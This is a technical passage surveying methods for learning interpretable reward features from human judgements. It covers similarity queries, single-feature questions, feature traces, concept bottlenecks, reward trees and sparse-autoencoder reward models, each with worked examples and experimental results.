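Psychologists have added assumptions about the axes to obtain dimensions that people can label. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) showed participants pictures of three objects at a time, from a set of 1,854, and asked them to choose the odd one out, which is the same task as picking the most similar pair. The model gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero, fitted to the participants' choices.

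These two restrictions largely fix the axes. Consider three objects with values for redness and for being food: a fire engine (1, 0), a loaf of bread (0, 1) and a tomato (1, 1). The model measures the similarity of two objects by multiplying their values on each dimension and adding up the products. Rotating the axes doesn't change this total. But a 45-degree rotation replaces the two dimensions with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The bread's values become 0.71 and −0.71, and the model doesn't allow negative values. If every dimension has at least one object that scores only on that dimension, the axes are fixed apart from their order. When there are no such objects, sparsity can help fix the axes, as it can for features learned from preferences.

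Whether the ban on negative values rules anything out also depends on how similarity is measured. Products of values change when the points shift, so the zero point is not arbitrary. If similarity depended only on distances, we could shift all the points until every value was positive without changing any similarity.

The 2020 model used 1.46 million judgements and found 49 dimensions. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) raised the total to 4.70 million judgements, from 12,340 people, and found 66 dimensions. That is a small fraction of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, but each picture still appeared about 7,600 times on average. The model needs this many judgements because it learns a separate list of numbers for every object, whereas SIRL's network can compute an embedding for a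 trajectory it has never seen. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* later used a pretrained vision network to predict the 66 values for new pictures of the same objects, such as a green apple instead of a red one.

The model trained on the larger dataset separated some features that the earlier model had merged. For example, it split a dimension that had mixed "plant-related" with "green". With 1.46 million judgements, non-negativity and sparsity weren't enough to separate these two features, probably because so many plants are green. The problem wasn't visible in prediction accuracy, since the earlier model's 49 dimensions predicted 64.6% of choices in new triplets and the later model's 66 predicted 64.1%, where guessing would get 33%.

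Those figures are close to the ceiling for any shared model, which is about 68% because people disagree with each other. But when the same person saw the same triplet twice, their answers agreed 86% of the time. (This may be too high, because only 16 to 20 other triplets came between, so people may have remembered their first answers.) Much of the apparent noise therefore seems to come from differences between people, which a single set of distances for everyone can't capture.

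*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* also found that its dimensions were highly reproducible and helped predict how people sort objects into categories and how typical they consider each object. In the 2020 study, people could also rate objects accurately along the dimensions. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because people had to apply the dimension to particular objects. To get the 66 dimensions, Hebart and colleagues trained 72 models from different random starting points and kept the most reproducible one.

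The approach also works for some narrower sets of images. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) used 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". The results depend on what people take the question to mean, though. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* had participants judge similarity by appearance, by concept and use, or by the context in which objects appear together. Similarly, asking people which two robot paths are most alike in safety, for example, would give different distances from asking which two look most alike.

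None of these studies learned a reward. They show that similarity judgements can produce readable features, but they used thousands of times more answers than SIRL and made assumptions that may not suit robot features. For example, an object can be "not at all food", but a cup's distance from a laptop has no comparable zero in ordinary use.

### From positions to camera images

SIRL's network received the exact positions of the robot and the objects, but most robots have to work from camera images. A pretrained vision network can turn these images into an embedding, which researchers can adjust to fit human judgements. For instance, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) adjusts the embedding with a learned matrix and shift, so that the network's odd-one-out choices agree better with people's choices about the 1,854 objects.

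In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to robot rewards. They define a robot's visual representation as matching a person's if, whenever two videos are compared with a third, the same one is more similar to it under both representations. Because this definition uses only similarity comparisons, two representations can match perfectly even if their coordinates don't correspond.

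However, their method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), asks people to rank three videos by preference rather than to say which look alike. It then assumes that the best video is more similar to the second-best than to the worst. A single coordinate, the reward itself, would satisfy every such answer, just as it can fit one person's ordinary preferences. Two videos that are equally good for different reasons can therefore end up with the same embedding. This means RAPL loses SIRL's main advantage, though it may need fewer answers to learn one person's reward for one task.

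RAPL starts with a vision network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusts only its last layer, which turns each video frame into 32 numbers. It measures the distance between two videos by optimal transport, which matches their frames to minimize the total mismatch. Suppose each video has two frames. The first frame of one video has mismatches of 0.1 and 0.9 with the first and second frames of the other, and its second frame has mismatches of 0.8 and 0.2. Matching the frames in order gives an average mismatch of 0.15, compared with 0.85 in the reverse order, so the distance is 0.15. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that video i is more similar to video j than to video k, with the negative distance in place of the reward.

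After this training, RAPL rewards a robot for producing frames that match those of a good demonstration.

The 2023 tests used simulated people and 150 rankings. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. Robots trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as those trained on the true reward, while the other methods barely exceeded 10%. Several of those methods matched frames to the same demonstrations using other representations, so the demonstrations alone don't explain RAPL's success. With only 25 rankings, RAPL still succeeded about 45% of the time. It also did well when the researchers trained the reward on videos of one model of robot arm and used it for another.

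Maps of which parts of the image most affected the embedding show that RAPL relied mainly on the objects and the goal, whereas a standard reward model trained on the same rankings relied more on the robot arm and the background. This suggests that RAPL picked out more relevant parts of the image, but the maps don't show whether its embedding represents the objects' shape and their distance from each other as separate features.

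Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, tested RAPL with human rankings on a real robot arm. A person wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, a bag of chips by its edges, and a fork by its handle before placing it gently in a bowl. For each task, the researchers trained a policy on 100 demonstrations that included good and bad ways of doing it. They then trained RAPL's reward on 20 human rankings and used that reward to produce 200 artificial rankings, from which the policy learned to favour the preferred behaviour. Collecting 200 rankings from a person would have taken about a day per task.

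The table shows how often the person approved of the robot's behaviour in 15 test set-ups.

| Task | Before adjustment | RAPL, 20 human rankings | Standard reward model, 20 rankings | Standard reward model, 60 rankings | 100 human rankings used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

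RAPL did clearly better than a standard reward model trained on the same 20 rankings. Its results are harder to compare with those of the policies trained directly on 100 human rankings, because a gap of 0.1 is only one or two of the 15 trials. The human rankings seem to have mattered less for the chips than for the cup or the fork. A representation trained on videos without any rankings scored 0.6 for the chips, but only 0.4 for the cup and 0.1 for the fork.

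## Asking people about one feature at a time

Similarity judgements determine the features only up to a rotation, because a person who compares whole behaviours considers every feature at once. Researchers can avoid this by asking about one named feature at a time. For example, they can ask which of two robot paths stays farther from the laptop, regardless of which path the person prefers.

### What a named feature rules out

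Suppose path A is 1 unit faster than path B but has 2 units less clearance from objects. If we ask which path is faster, the person picks A. A network that has learned the coordinate s + c (speed plus clearance) gives A a value 1 lower than B's, so it wrongly predicts B. With enough pairs like this, a coordinate of the form a·s + b·c can fit every answer about speed only if a is positive and b is zero. Answers about clearance constrain the second coordinate in the same way. The change-of-basis matrix M can then only stretch or shrink each feature separately. The order of the features is also fixed, because each coordinate corresponds to the feature named in the question.

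Error-free answers show only which path has more of a feature, not how much more, so they fit clearance and the square of clearance equally well. The two behave differently in a weighted sum, because with the square, moving from 1 metre away to 2 counts three times as much as moving from 0 to 1. The answers also cover only the situations in the questions, so if a laptop never moves, they may not distinguish distance to the laptop from distance to the table's edge. And people aren't asked about features that nobody thought to list.

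### Naming the feature that decided a choice

The simplest feature questions help find the weights of features that are already given. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two paths for a self-driving car and asked which they preferred, then which feature was most responsible for the preference. The reward had seven written features, including speed, distance to other cars and alignment with the road.

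Each answer therefore consists of a choice and the name of a feature, f. The choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the name follows a similar formula:

P(f) = exp(β θ_f |ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β θᵢ |ΔΦᵢ|)

Here ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two paths on feature f, θ_f is the feature's weight, and β measures how reliably the person picks the feature that contributed most. If a weight is negative, we use its absolute value. The program applies Bayes' rule instead of minimising a loss. It multiplies the probability of each possible set of weights by the probability of both answers given those weights.

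In the original cup example, distance, height and lean contributed 2, −0.5 and −0.5 to the difference in reward between the two trajectories. With β = 1, the owner would name distance with probability 0.69. Someone who likes cups held high could have made the same choice, but that explanation becomes less likely once the owner names distance.

The program chooses the question expected to rule out the most sets of weights, and the paths in that question tend to differ on only a few features. In a pilot study, people also chose more consistently between these paths. The estimated reliability of their choices was 5.65, compared with 1.6 for ordinary comparisons. If one path's reward is 0.5 higher, a person picks it 94% of the time at a reliability of 5.65 and 69% of the time at 1.6.

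Ten students then answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature question. The program learned a reward from each set and used it to plan paths for ten new road scenes. Participants chose the path based on feature questions 74% of the time. Both sets had the same number of comparisons, but the feature questions took more effort because each required a second answer.

Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know" to the feature question. In a simulation with one set of true weights, this raised the probability the program assigned to weights near the true ones from about 0.6 to at least 0.8. But when the program also predicted which questions people would skip and used those predictions to choose its questions, the probability fell to 0.23. The researchers suspect that their rule for selecting questions works badly with these predictions.

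### Features that people leave out

If someone explains a choice by mentioning two features, a listener may assume that the others didn't matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, built this assumption into reward learning. Their main example is a person choosing mushrooms that vary in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The person says which of two mushrooms they prefer, then which one's colour they prefer, and so on for the other features. They also describe what mattered to them.

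The reward is a weighted sum of separate rewards for each feature, such as a reward for being green. Training minimises

loss = ½ · (loss on whole mushrooms) + ½ · (loss on single features)

Both parts use the Bradley–Terry formula, the first on the mushrooms' total rewards and the second on one feature's reward at a time.

The program then creates extra comparisons by swapping the values of unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's choice the same. If the person mentions only colour and shape, there are 15 ways to swap one or more of the four remaining features, so one answer can produce 15 new comparisons. If the chosen mushroom is heavier before the swap and lighter after it, weight can't help to predict the choice, so training pushes its influence towards zero.

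The assumption fails if people leave out features that matter a little. Suppose path A beats path B by 1 on distance, 0.6 on height and 0.6 on lean, and the owner mentions only distance. After we swap height and lean, the true difference is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so B is better, but the program still records a preference for A. Peng and colleagues limit this error by swapping only the values in the pair being compared, so they treat an unmentioned feature as unimportant only for that choice.

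In simulations with error-free answers, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary training did. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features affected the reward. The method also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 listed the features that real people mentioned in their written descriptions.

For the mushroom task, the researchers also recruited 36 people and divided them into three groups, which each answered 30 questions in a different format. People who compared every feature as well as the whole mushrooms found the task harder and more frustrating than people who compared only whole mushrooms, and they took longer. People who also described what mattered did not differ significantly from the whole-mushroom group on any of these measures. This is odd because, according to the paper, they compared features as well as writing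 descriptions. They may have compared only the features they mentioned, or the groups of 12 may have differed by chance.

The method also works only if a preference can be divided into features. Peng and colleagues point out that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. Swapping feature values, which is easy for mushrooms, is hard for text because nobody can simply exchange the toxicity of two replies.

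### Feature traces

Both of these methods start with written features. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets people teach a robot a new one. The person gives a "feature trace" by guiding the robot's arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, they start with the robot's hand directly above the laptop and move it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance.

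A trace is a sequence of states in which the feature should only decrease, so every pair of states in it gives a comparison. The traces that the researchers recorded on a real arm had 39 states on average, and a trace of that length contains 741 pairs. A neural network φ learns the feature from these pairs with the loss

L = − Σ log P(s > s′) − λ Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)]

where P(s > s′) is the Bradley–Terry probability, with φ in place of the reward. The first sum covers pairs from the same trace in which s comes before s′. The second covers pairs of starting states and pairs of end states from different traces. It is smallest when the two states in a pair have the same value, which puts all the traces on a common scale.

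The second sum also helps to isolate the feature. Suppose every trace starts high above the laptop and moves outwards and down. Height then falls along with closeness, so a mixture of the two fits the data. If the traces start at different heights, the network has to learn to ignore height in order to give the starts equal values. The method therefore depends on the person varying everything except the named feature.

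Traces also don't determine the shape of the scale, because they show that the feature decreases but not how fast. Where a person ends a trace also partly reflects their preference. If someone stops 30 cm from the laptop, the robot learns that 30 cm is far enough.

Bobu and colleagues report in their 2022 paper that researchers familiar with the method taught six features to a robot arm with seven joints. They compared the learned features with the intended ones at 10,000 positions, many far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach the distance to a table or to a laptop. A feature that penalised being above either of two objects, and to a lesser extent passing between them, needed more. The researchers also taught the laptop feature with the laptop in various places and tested it with the laptop somewhere new, which checks whether the robot had learned the distance to the table's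 edge instead.

Some of the success came from choosing the network's inputs. The network picked up spurious correlations when it received 36 numbers describing the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the hand. The researchers therefore gave it either positions or orientation, depending on the feature. An automatic rule for choosing between them was right in about 85% of experiments. For the two objects, the network learned the fine detail only when its input was limited to the nine numbers that mattered.

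Traces led to more accurate rewards than demonstrations. In three tasks, a robot that already had two features was taught a third with traces, and the rewards it then learned were compared with those of a network that learned from demonstrations. The network also received the two known features, and its demonstrations contained more states than the traces did, but its rewards were less accurate for every amount of data tested and varied more depending on which demonstrations it received.

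Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. The features they taught were much closer in quality to the researchers' than to an untrained network's, and still led to better rewards than expert demonstrations on the real arm. The advantage was less clear in the 2022 paper when every feature in the reward had to come from novices' traces.

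### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot needs some way of knowing when to ask for a trace. Bobu and colleagues use corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot first works out how the push changes its path and what values its known features take on the new path. It then computes the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values. Its confidence that the known features explain the correction is

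β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

where a is the actual push and a* is the smallest sufficient one. If the person pushed much harder than the known features required, they were probably trying to change something else.

Suppose the robot knows only about height and lean, and the person pushes the arm 5 units sideways, away from a laptop, and 1 unit down. The squared size of this push is 26. A push of 1 unit straight down, with a squared size of 1, would have changed the height just as much, so the difference is 25 and the confidence is proportional to 0.04. If the person had meant only to lower the arm and had accidentally pushed it 0.5 units sideways, the difference would be 0.25 and the confidence would be proportional to 4.

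When the confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks for traces and adds the new feature with a weight of zero. It then uses the original push to update that weight.

A low value signals that something is missing but not what, so the method relies on the person knowing what they were correcting. A clumsy push can also produce a low value when nothing is missing. The robot can also overlook a feature that is missing. If moving away from the laptop always lowers the arm as well, the robot may interpret the push as an efficient way to change the height and not ask. It also won't detect a missing feature that never prompts a correction.

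### Features that depend on context

The distance from a robot's hand to a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly matters when it is off. A reward with a fixed weight on distance can't express this. In the contextual method that outperformed shared layers earlier, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues replace each written feature with a calibrated feature:

φ′ᵢ(s) = gᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

Here φᵢ(s) is the written feature, such as distance to the stove, and gᵢ is a small network that also takes the whole state s as input, including the stove's heat, and outputs a value from 0 to 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features, so the weights still describe what a person cares about. Each gᵢ describes how the situation affects its feature.

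For the researchers' simulated person, for example, the calibrated stove feature at 80% of the maximum distance is 1 when the stove is off, 0.74 at half heat and 0.24 at full heat. At the maximum distance, it is 1 in all three cases.

To learn g, the robot shows two states and asks in which one it better respects the named feature, given the context. The person picks the first (recorded as 1), the second (0), or neither (0.5). The loss for each answer y is

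−y · log P(s₁ > s₂) − (1 − y) · log P(s₂ > s₁)

with the calibrated feature in the Bradley–Terry formula, and answers of "equal" count ten times as much as the others. These answers are important because they show where the feature makes no difference. If the stove is off in both states, for example, the person should call them equal however far apart the two distances are.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated three tasks, in which an arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They trained each method on 100 questions if the context affected one feature, or 300 if it affected all three, and then taught it ten new rewards with ordinary preference comparisons. Calibrated features needed a tenth as many of these comparisons as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. After five comparisons, the largest gain was in the block task when heat affected the stove feature. Calibrated features predicted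 80.2% of choices correctly there, compared with 65.3% for the best baseline. When context affected all three features, the gains after five comparisons were between 4 and 9 percentage points.

The tenfold saving doesn't include the first round of 100 questions. If the method then needs 5 comparisons and a baseline needs 50, the totals are 105 and 150, a saving of 30%. If the same person teaches ten tasks, the totals are 150 and 600, because the first round happens only once. The single-feature experiments also favoured the method by telling it which feature depended on context, so it could spend all 100 questions on that feature.

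The learned features were less accurate in situations that the questions rarely covered. They often failed to stay constant when the stove was off or the cup was empty. In the simulation, the stove feature is 1 everywhere only when the heat is exactly zero, and states drawn at random from a continuous range almost never have zero heat.

Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from a stove. They answered 100 questions about each feature. On a scale from 4 to 28, they rated the original feature and versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers, without knowing which was which. The average ratings were 12.3, 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, so the second 50 questions added little. The ratings show that people recognised their preferences in the result, but the study did not measure accuracy independently.

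Participants also disagreed about what respecting a feature means. For the stove, seven gave the same general rule, that the hand should stay farther from a hotter stove. The other five each described a variant. One wanted the hand at least half the counter's width away whenever the stove was on at all, and another made an exception for holding a spatula. A calibrated feature therefore matches one person's idea of a proper distance, which may differ from what someone else means by the same name.

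### A reward for each named value

Named features can also be moral values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of labels for the values that matter in a given setting. For each value, they use comparisons about that value to learn a separate reward that measures how well behaviour serves it. Each agent has its own weights on these rewards, which the researchers call its value system. The total reward is the usual weighted sum.

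Both of their test cases were simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. In the driving simulation, correlations among the values made it harder to learn an agent's weights. Naming the features can't solve this problem. Suppose the faster route always saves fuel too, and its advantage is the same size on both scales. Weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0) on speed and economy then lead to the same choices, even if we know what speed and economy mean. To learn the weights, the researchers would need choices between a faster route and a more economical one.

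In this model, agents can weight the values differently, but each value means the same thing to all of them. The stove study suggests this may be too simple for people, since 5 of the 12 participants had their own version of an idea much more concrete than a value.

### The amount of work involved

The table compares what each person provided in the four user studies, leaving out practice rounds.

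| Input | Human effort | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the deciding feature | 20 comparisons, each with a feature's name | Weights on seven written features |
| Pragmatic feature preferences | 30 comparisons with feature preferences and descriptions, five for each of six assigned rewards | How six written features affect each reward |
| Feature traces | 10 traces per feature | New features |
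| Contextual queries | 100 questions per feature, though 50 did almost as well | How context changes written features |

The amounts aren't directly comparable, because a trace takes longer to give than a choice between two pictures and contains hundreds of comparisons. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues told participants to expect 100 contextual questions to take 8 to 10 minutes. The time grows in proportion to the number of features, so asking 100 questions about each feature would take around half an hour for three features and between 8.5 and 11 hours for 64. Similarity queries avoid this increase because each answer can reflect every feature at once.

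### Whether people can isolate a feature

All of these methods assume that people can judge the named feature without being influenced by other features. If they can't, the learned features will again be mixtures. Suppose a person's answers about speed follow s + 0.2c, because paths with more clearance look faster to them, and their answers about clearance follow c + 0.2s. If s and c are independent and vary equally, the learned "speed" still has a correlation of 0.98 with true speed. As with any change of basis, held-out preference accuracy won't reveal the mixing, but the mixing affects editing. For someone who weights speed and clearance equally, switching off the learned "speed" leaves a sixth of the weight on true speed and removes a sixth of the weight on clearance.

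The most direct evidence comes from feature traces, because Bobu and colleagues compared what people taught with a known correct answer. People did fairly well, but the researchers had described each feature and shown it in three dimensions beforehand. They note that this doesn't show whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as they would after correcting a robot. A single error score also can't show whether errors came from interference by other features or from imprecise traces.

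The other studies gave participants similar help. Peng and colleagues assigned the preferences and trained people to calculate a mushroom's score from its features, so people didn't have to work out the reasons for their own choices. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues told participants which part of the context to think about, and hid the laptop because it was irrelevant. In the driving study, people had to explain their own preferences, and their pilot answers were far from random. But the paths the program had chosen differed in only a few ways, which partly isolated the features for them.

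A stricter test would show people two paths that match on the named feature but differ on another, and count how often they call the two equal. A simulator can easily produce such pairs for speed or distance. Producing them is harder for comfort, which Bobu and colleagues give as an example of a feature so abstract that people might not know how to teach it. Concept labels for chatbot replies have the same problem, since a rater judging politeness may also be responding to length or warmth.

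## Attaching names to learned features

Single-feature questions give each feature a name from the start, but every name needs its own set of human answers. Most chatbot reward models have thousands of coordinates that nobody has asked about. To get names with fewer human answers, designers can fix a list of attributes before training and make the reward depend only on those, or they can train the network first and have another language model describe what it learned. With a fixed list, the score for a named attribute may also measure something else. Descriptions written after training are guesses about when a feature is active, so researchers have to test them.

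### Rewards computed from named scores

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from its input, then computes its output from those predictions alone. The design dates from 2020 and is common in image classification. A network might first predict the colours of a bird's beak and throat, then predict the species from those colours. If it gets the species wrong, a person can see which colour prediction was wrong and correct it.

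Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model this way. It scores each reply on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward is

r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the list of ten scores for reply y to prompt x, and w(x) is a list of weights that depends on the prompt. Suppose one reply beats another by 1 on correctness and loses by 1 on readability. If a medical question has weights of 2 and 0.5 on these concepts, the first reply wins by 1.5. If a request for a bedtime story has weights of 0.5 and 1, it loses by 0.5.

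Training uses two kinds of label, which are weighted equally in the loss. One records which reply is preferred overall, and the other records which reply is better on a particular concept. The concept labels tie each score to its name, but they are expensive to collect. UltraFeedback, the dataset in this study, has about 64,000 prompts, so labelling all ten concepts for one pair of replies per prompt would take about 640,000 judgements.

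Laguna and colleagues therefore let the program choose which labels to buy. Each candidate is one concept for one pair of replies, and the program picks those with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the averages run over versions of the network that are all plausible given the labels so far. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative.) If every version gives a 50% chance that the first reply is more readable, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is 0, because the versions all make the same prediction. If half the versions give 95% and the other half give 5%, the average is still 50%, but each version's entropy is only 0.29 bits. The gain is then 0.71 bits, because the answer would indicate which half is right.

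In tests with five random seeds, this rule improved concept accuracy faster than picking labels at random. A rule that combined a concept's uncertainty with its influence on the reward came second, and a rule based on the variance of the predicted scores hardly helped. Accuracy on overall preferences was about the same under every rule, so a designer could not have used it alone to tell which network's scores best matched their names.

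GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers computed the overall preferences as a weighted sum of those labels. No human judged any of the replies. Because the preferences were computed entirely from the ten concepts, the experiment doesn't show whether those concepts would be enough to explain people's choices.

The benefit of choosing labels also depended on the language model that supplied the embeddings. Choosing labels helped with Llama 2, which came out before UltraFeedback. With the newer Llama 3, the embeddings already correlated strongly with the concepts, and extra labels added little. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had seen the dataset during training. Llama 3 might also represent the concepts more clearly because it is a better model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

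### Leakage

A concept score can carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose people prefer correct replies and also short ones, but length isn't on the list of concepts. A network could give these scores for correctness:

| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Incorrect | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Every correct reply scores higher than every incorrect one, so the scores agree with all the correctness labels, but they also depend on length. If correctness has a weight of 10, a short correct reply beats a long correct one by 1, and the model predicts that people will choose the short one 73% of the time. A designer who doubled the weight to make correctness matter more would raise that figure to 88%, unknowingly strengthening the preference for short replies.

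Training encourages leakage when people choose partly for reasons that aren't on the list, because the extra information makes the predicted choices more accurate. A network can therefore predict both concepts and preferences accurately and still leak. Comparing replies that have the same concept label is a better check, because it shows whether the score still varies with something else, such as length. In the experiment by Laguna and colleagues, leakage could have done little to improve the predictions, since nothing outside the ten concepts affected the preferences.

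### Wrong concept labels

Even without leakage, a named feature's score can be wrong if the labels used to train it are wrong. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that wrong labels reduced the performance of image classifiers by 25% in some cases. Some errors come from tired or subjective labellers. Others come from training, which often crops images at random and can remove the part a label describes, such as a beak.

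The proposed remedy changes the loss. Training samples a value for each concept from the network's predicted probabilities and adjusts the network only when the sample differs from the label. If the network gives the label a probability of p, the adjustment is on average proportional to (1 − p)², compared with 1 − p for the standard loss. At p = 0.5, this halves the adjustment from 0.5 to 0.25. Wrong labels therefore have less influence. But the reduction is small when the network gives the label a low probability, which is often a sign that the label is wrong. At p = 0.1, the adjustment falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. The new loss still outperformed the standard one on three real datasets, with and without added errors.

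Consistent labeling errors are a harder problem. If the language model that supplies the labels tends to rate longer replies as more helpful, the network will learn a "helpfulness" score that partly measures length. That score would pass any test that used labels from the same source. Penaloza and colleagues' loss wouldn't help, because nothing in training would lead the network's predictions to differ from the labels.

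### Reward trees and language-guided selection

If a program can compute the named features directly, as it can for a robot's distances and angles, there are no learned scores for other information to leak into. The remaining task is to choose the features and combine them in a way people can understand.

A reward tree combines features through a series of yes-or-no questions. For a robot carrying a cup, the first question might be whether its hand is within 30 cm of a laptop. If so, the reward for that moment is −2. If not, the next question is whether the cup leans more than 10 degrees, and the reward is −1 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. A path with 18 good moments and three leaning ones scores 15, and anyone can trace where the points came from. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees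 from preference comparisons. A follow-up, *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), found them broadly competitive with neural networks on complex tasks.

Each question concerns a single feature, so a tree can't replace speed and clearance with their sum and difference. However, the reward changes only in steps. In the example, moving the hand from 29 cm to 31 cm raises the reward by 3, while moving it from 31 cm to 60 cm changes nothing. Approximating a smooth trade-off between two features takes many questions, which makes the tree harder to read. A tree can also use the wrong feature, such as the distance to the table's edge when the laptop is always at the edge.

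Language models can help with that choice. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a user describes a task in words and a language model selects which features of the scene matter. The program hides the rest before the robot learns from demonstrations. In simulated tasks, the selections resembled those that people designed by hand and took a fraction of the time. The robot was also less affected by spurious correlations, since it couldn't learn from objects that were hidden from it.

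A description often leaves out what the user cares about. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) therefore looks for changes in the user's behaviour. If someone starts taking a detour, a language model suggests preferences that might explain it and asks the user when it is unsure. *Masked IRL* (2025) applies the idea to rewards by training a reward network to give the same output when irrelevant parts of the state change.

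A network can still mix the inputs when the right ones are selected. If the language model hides the laptop when the owner cares about it, the robot will lack that feature.

### Sparse autoencoders inside reward models

Researchers who want to name features after training need features that are simple enough to describe, which a sparse autoencoder is meant to provide. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature in its dictionary is active, and its decoder stores a direction in the embedding for each feature.

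Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on 50 million text sequences, using the embedding that a language model's middle layer computes at the end of a sentence. For the larger of the two language models they used, the dictionary has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then discarded the layers above the autoencoder and trained the rest on 80,000 preference comparisons. The reward is

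r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. For example, if a reply activates three features with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and their weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the reward is 2 − 2 + 0.2 = 0.2. Halving the second weight raises it to 1.2, and replies that don't activate that feature keep the same reward.

To name the features, Zhang and colleagues collected passages that activated each one and asked GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. Several descriptions sound like reasons for approval or disapproval, such as calculations and programming, which has a positive weight, and harmful actions and advice, which has a negative weight. But some labels fit their examples only loosely. The passages for "ethical considerations" include a routine invitation to ask more questions, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live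 frugally and change address often. A different language model might also have written different descriptions, just as concept directions varied with the model that wrote the examples.

SARM's largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for the best conventional model of similar origin and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. Having readable parts didn't reduce accuracy in the largest version, although two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

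The researchers also edited the reward by finding the feature most associated with safe replies and multiplying its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for good replies to safety-related prompts and stayed largely unchanged for everything else. This shows the feature is active mostly on the right kind of reply. The edit doesn't test GPT-4o's label, because the researchers chose the feature by comparing its activity on preferred and rejected replies.

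Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder but kept training the layers below it on preferences, which could make the names less reliable. Those layers can change what activates a feature, and could make a feature carry information about approval in general, similar to leakage in a concept bottleneck. The labels come from the finished model, so they aren't out of date, but the features may be less pure than those of the original autoencoder.

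### Names that don't describe the input

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) left the language model unchanged and trained only a small scoring network on top. It compared how often each feature in an existing dictionary was active on good and bad replies, and kept the 128 features with the largest difference in each direction. The scoring network receives the reply's embedding projected onto the decoder directions of these 256 features. The table shows how often the network picked the better reply with this input and with three alternatives.

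| Input to the scoring network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activity of the autoencoder's features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The whole embedding | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions did almost as well as the selected ones, so most of the accuracy can't come from finding the features behind people's preferences. But the selected directions had a small advantage over the whole embedding in another test, where Liu and colleagues used each reward model to filter data for training a chatbot. The chatbot did 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points better with SparseRM.

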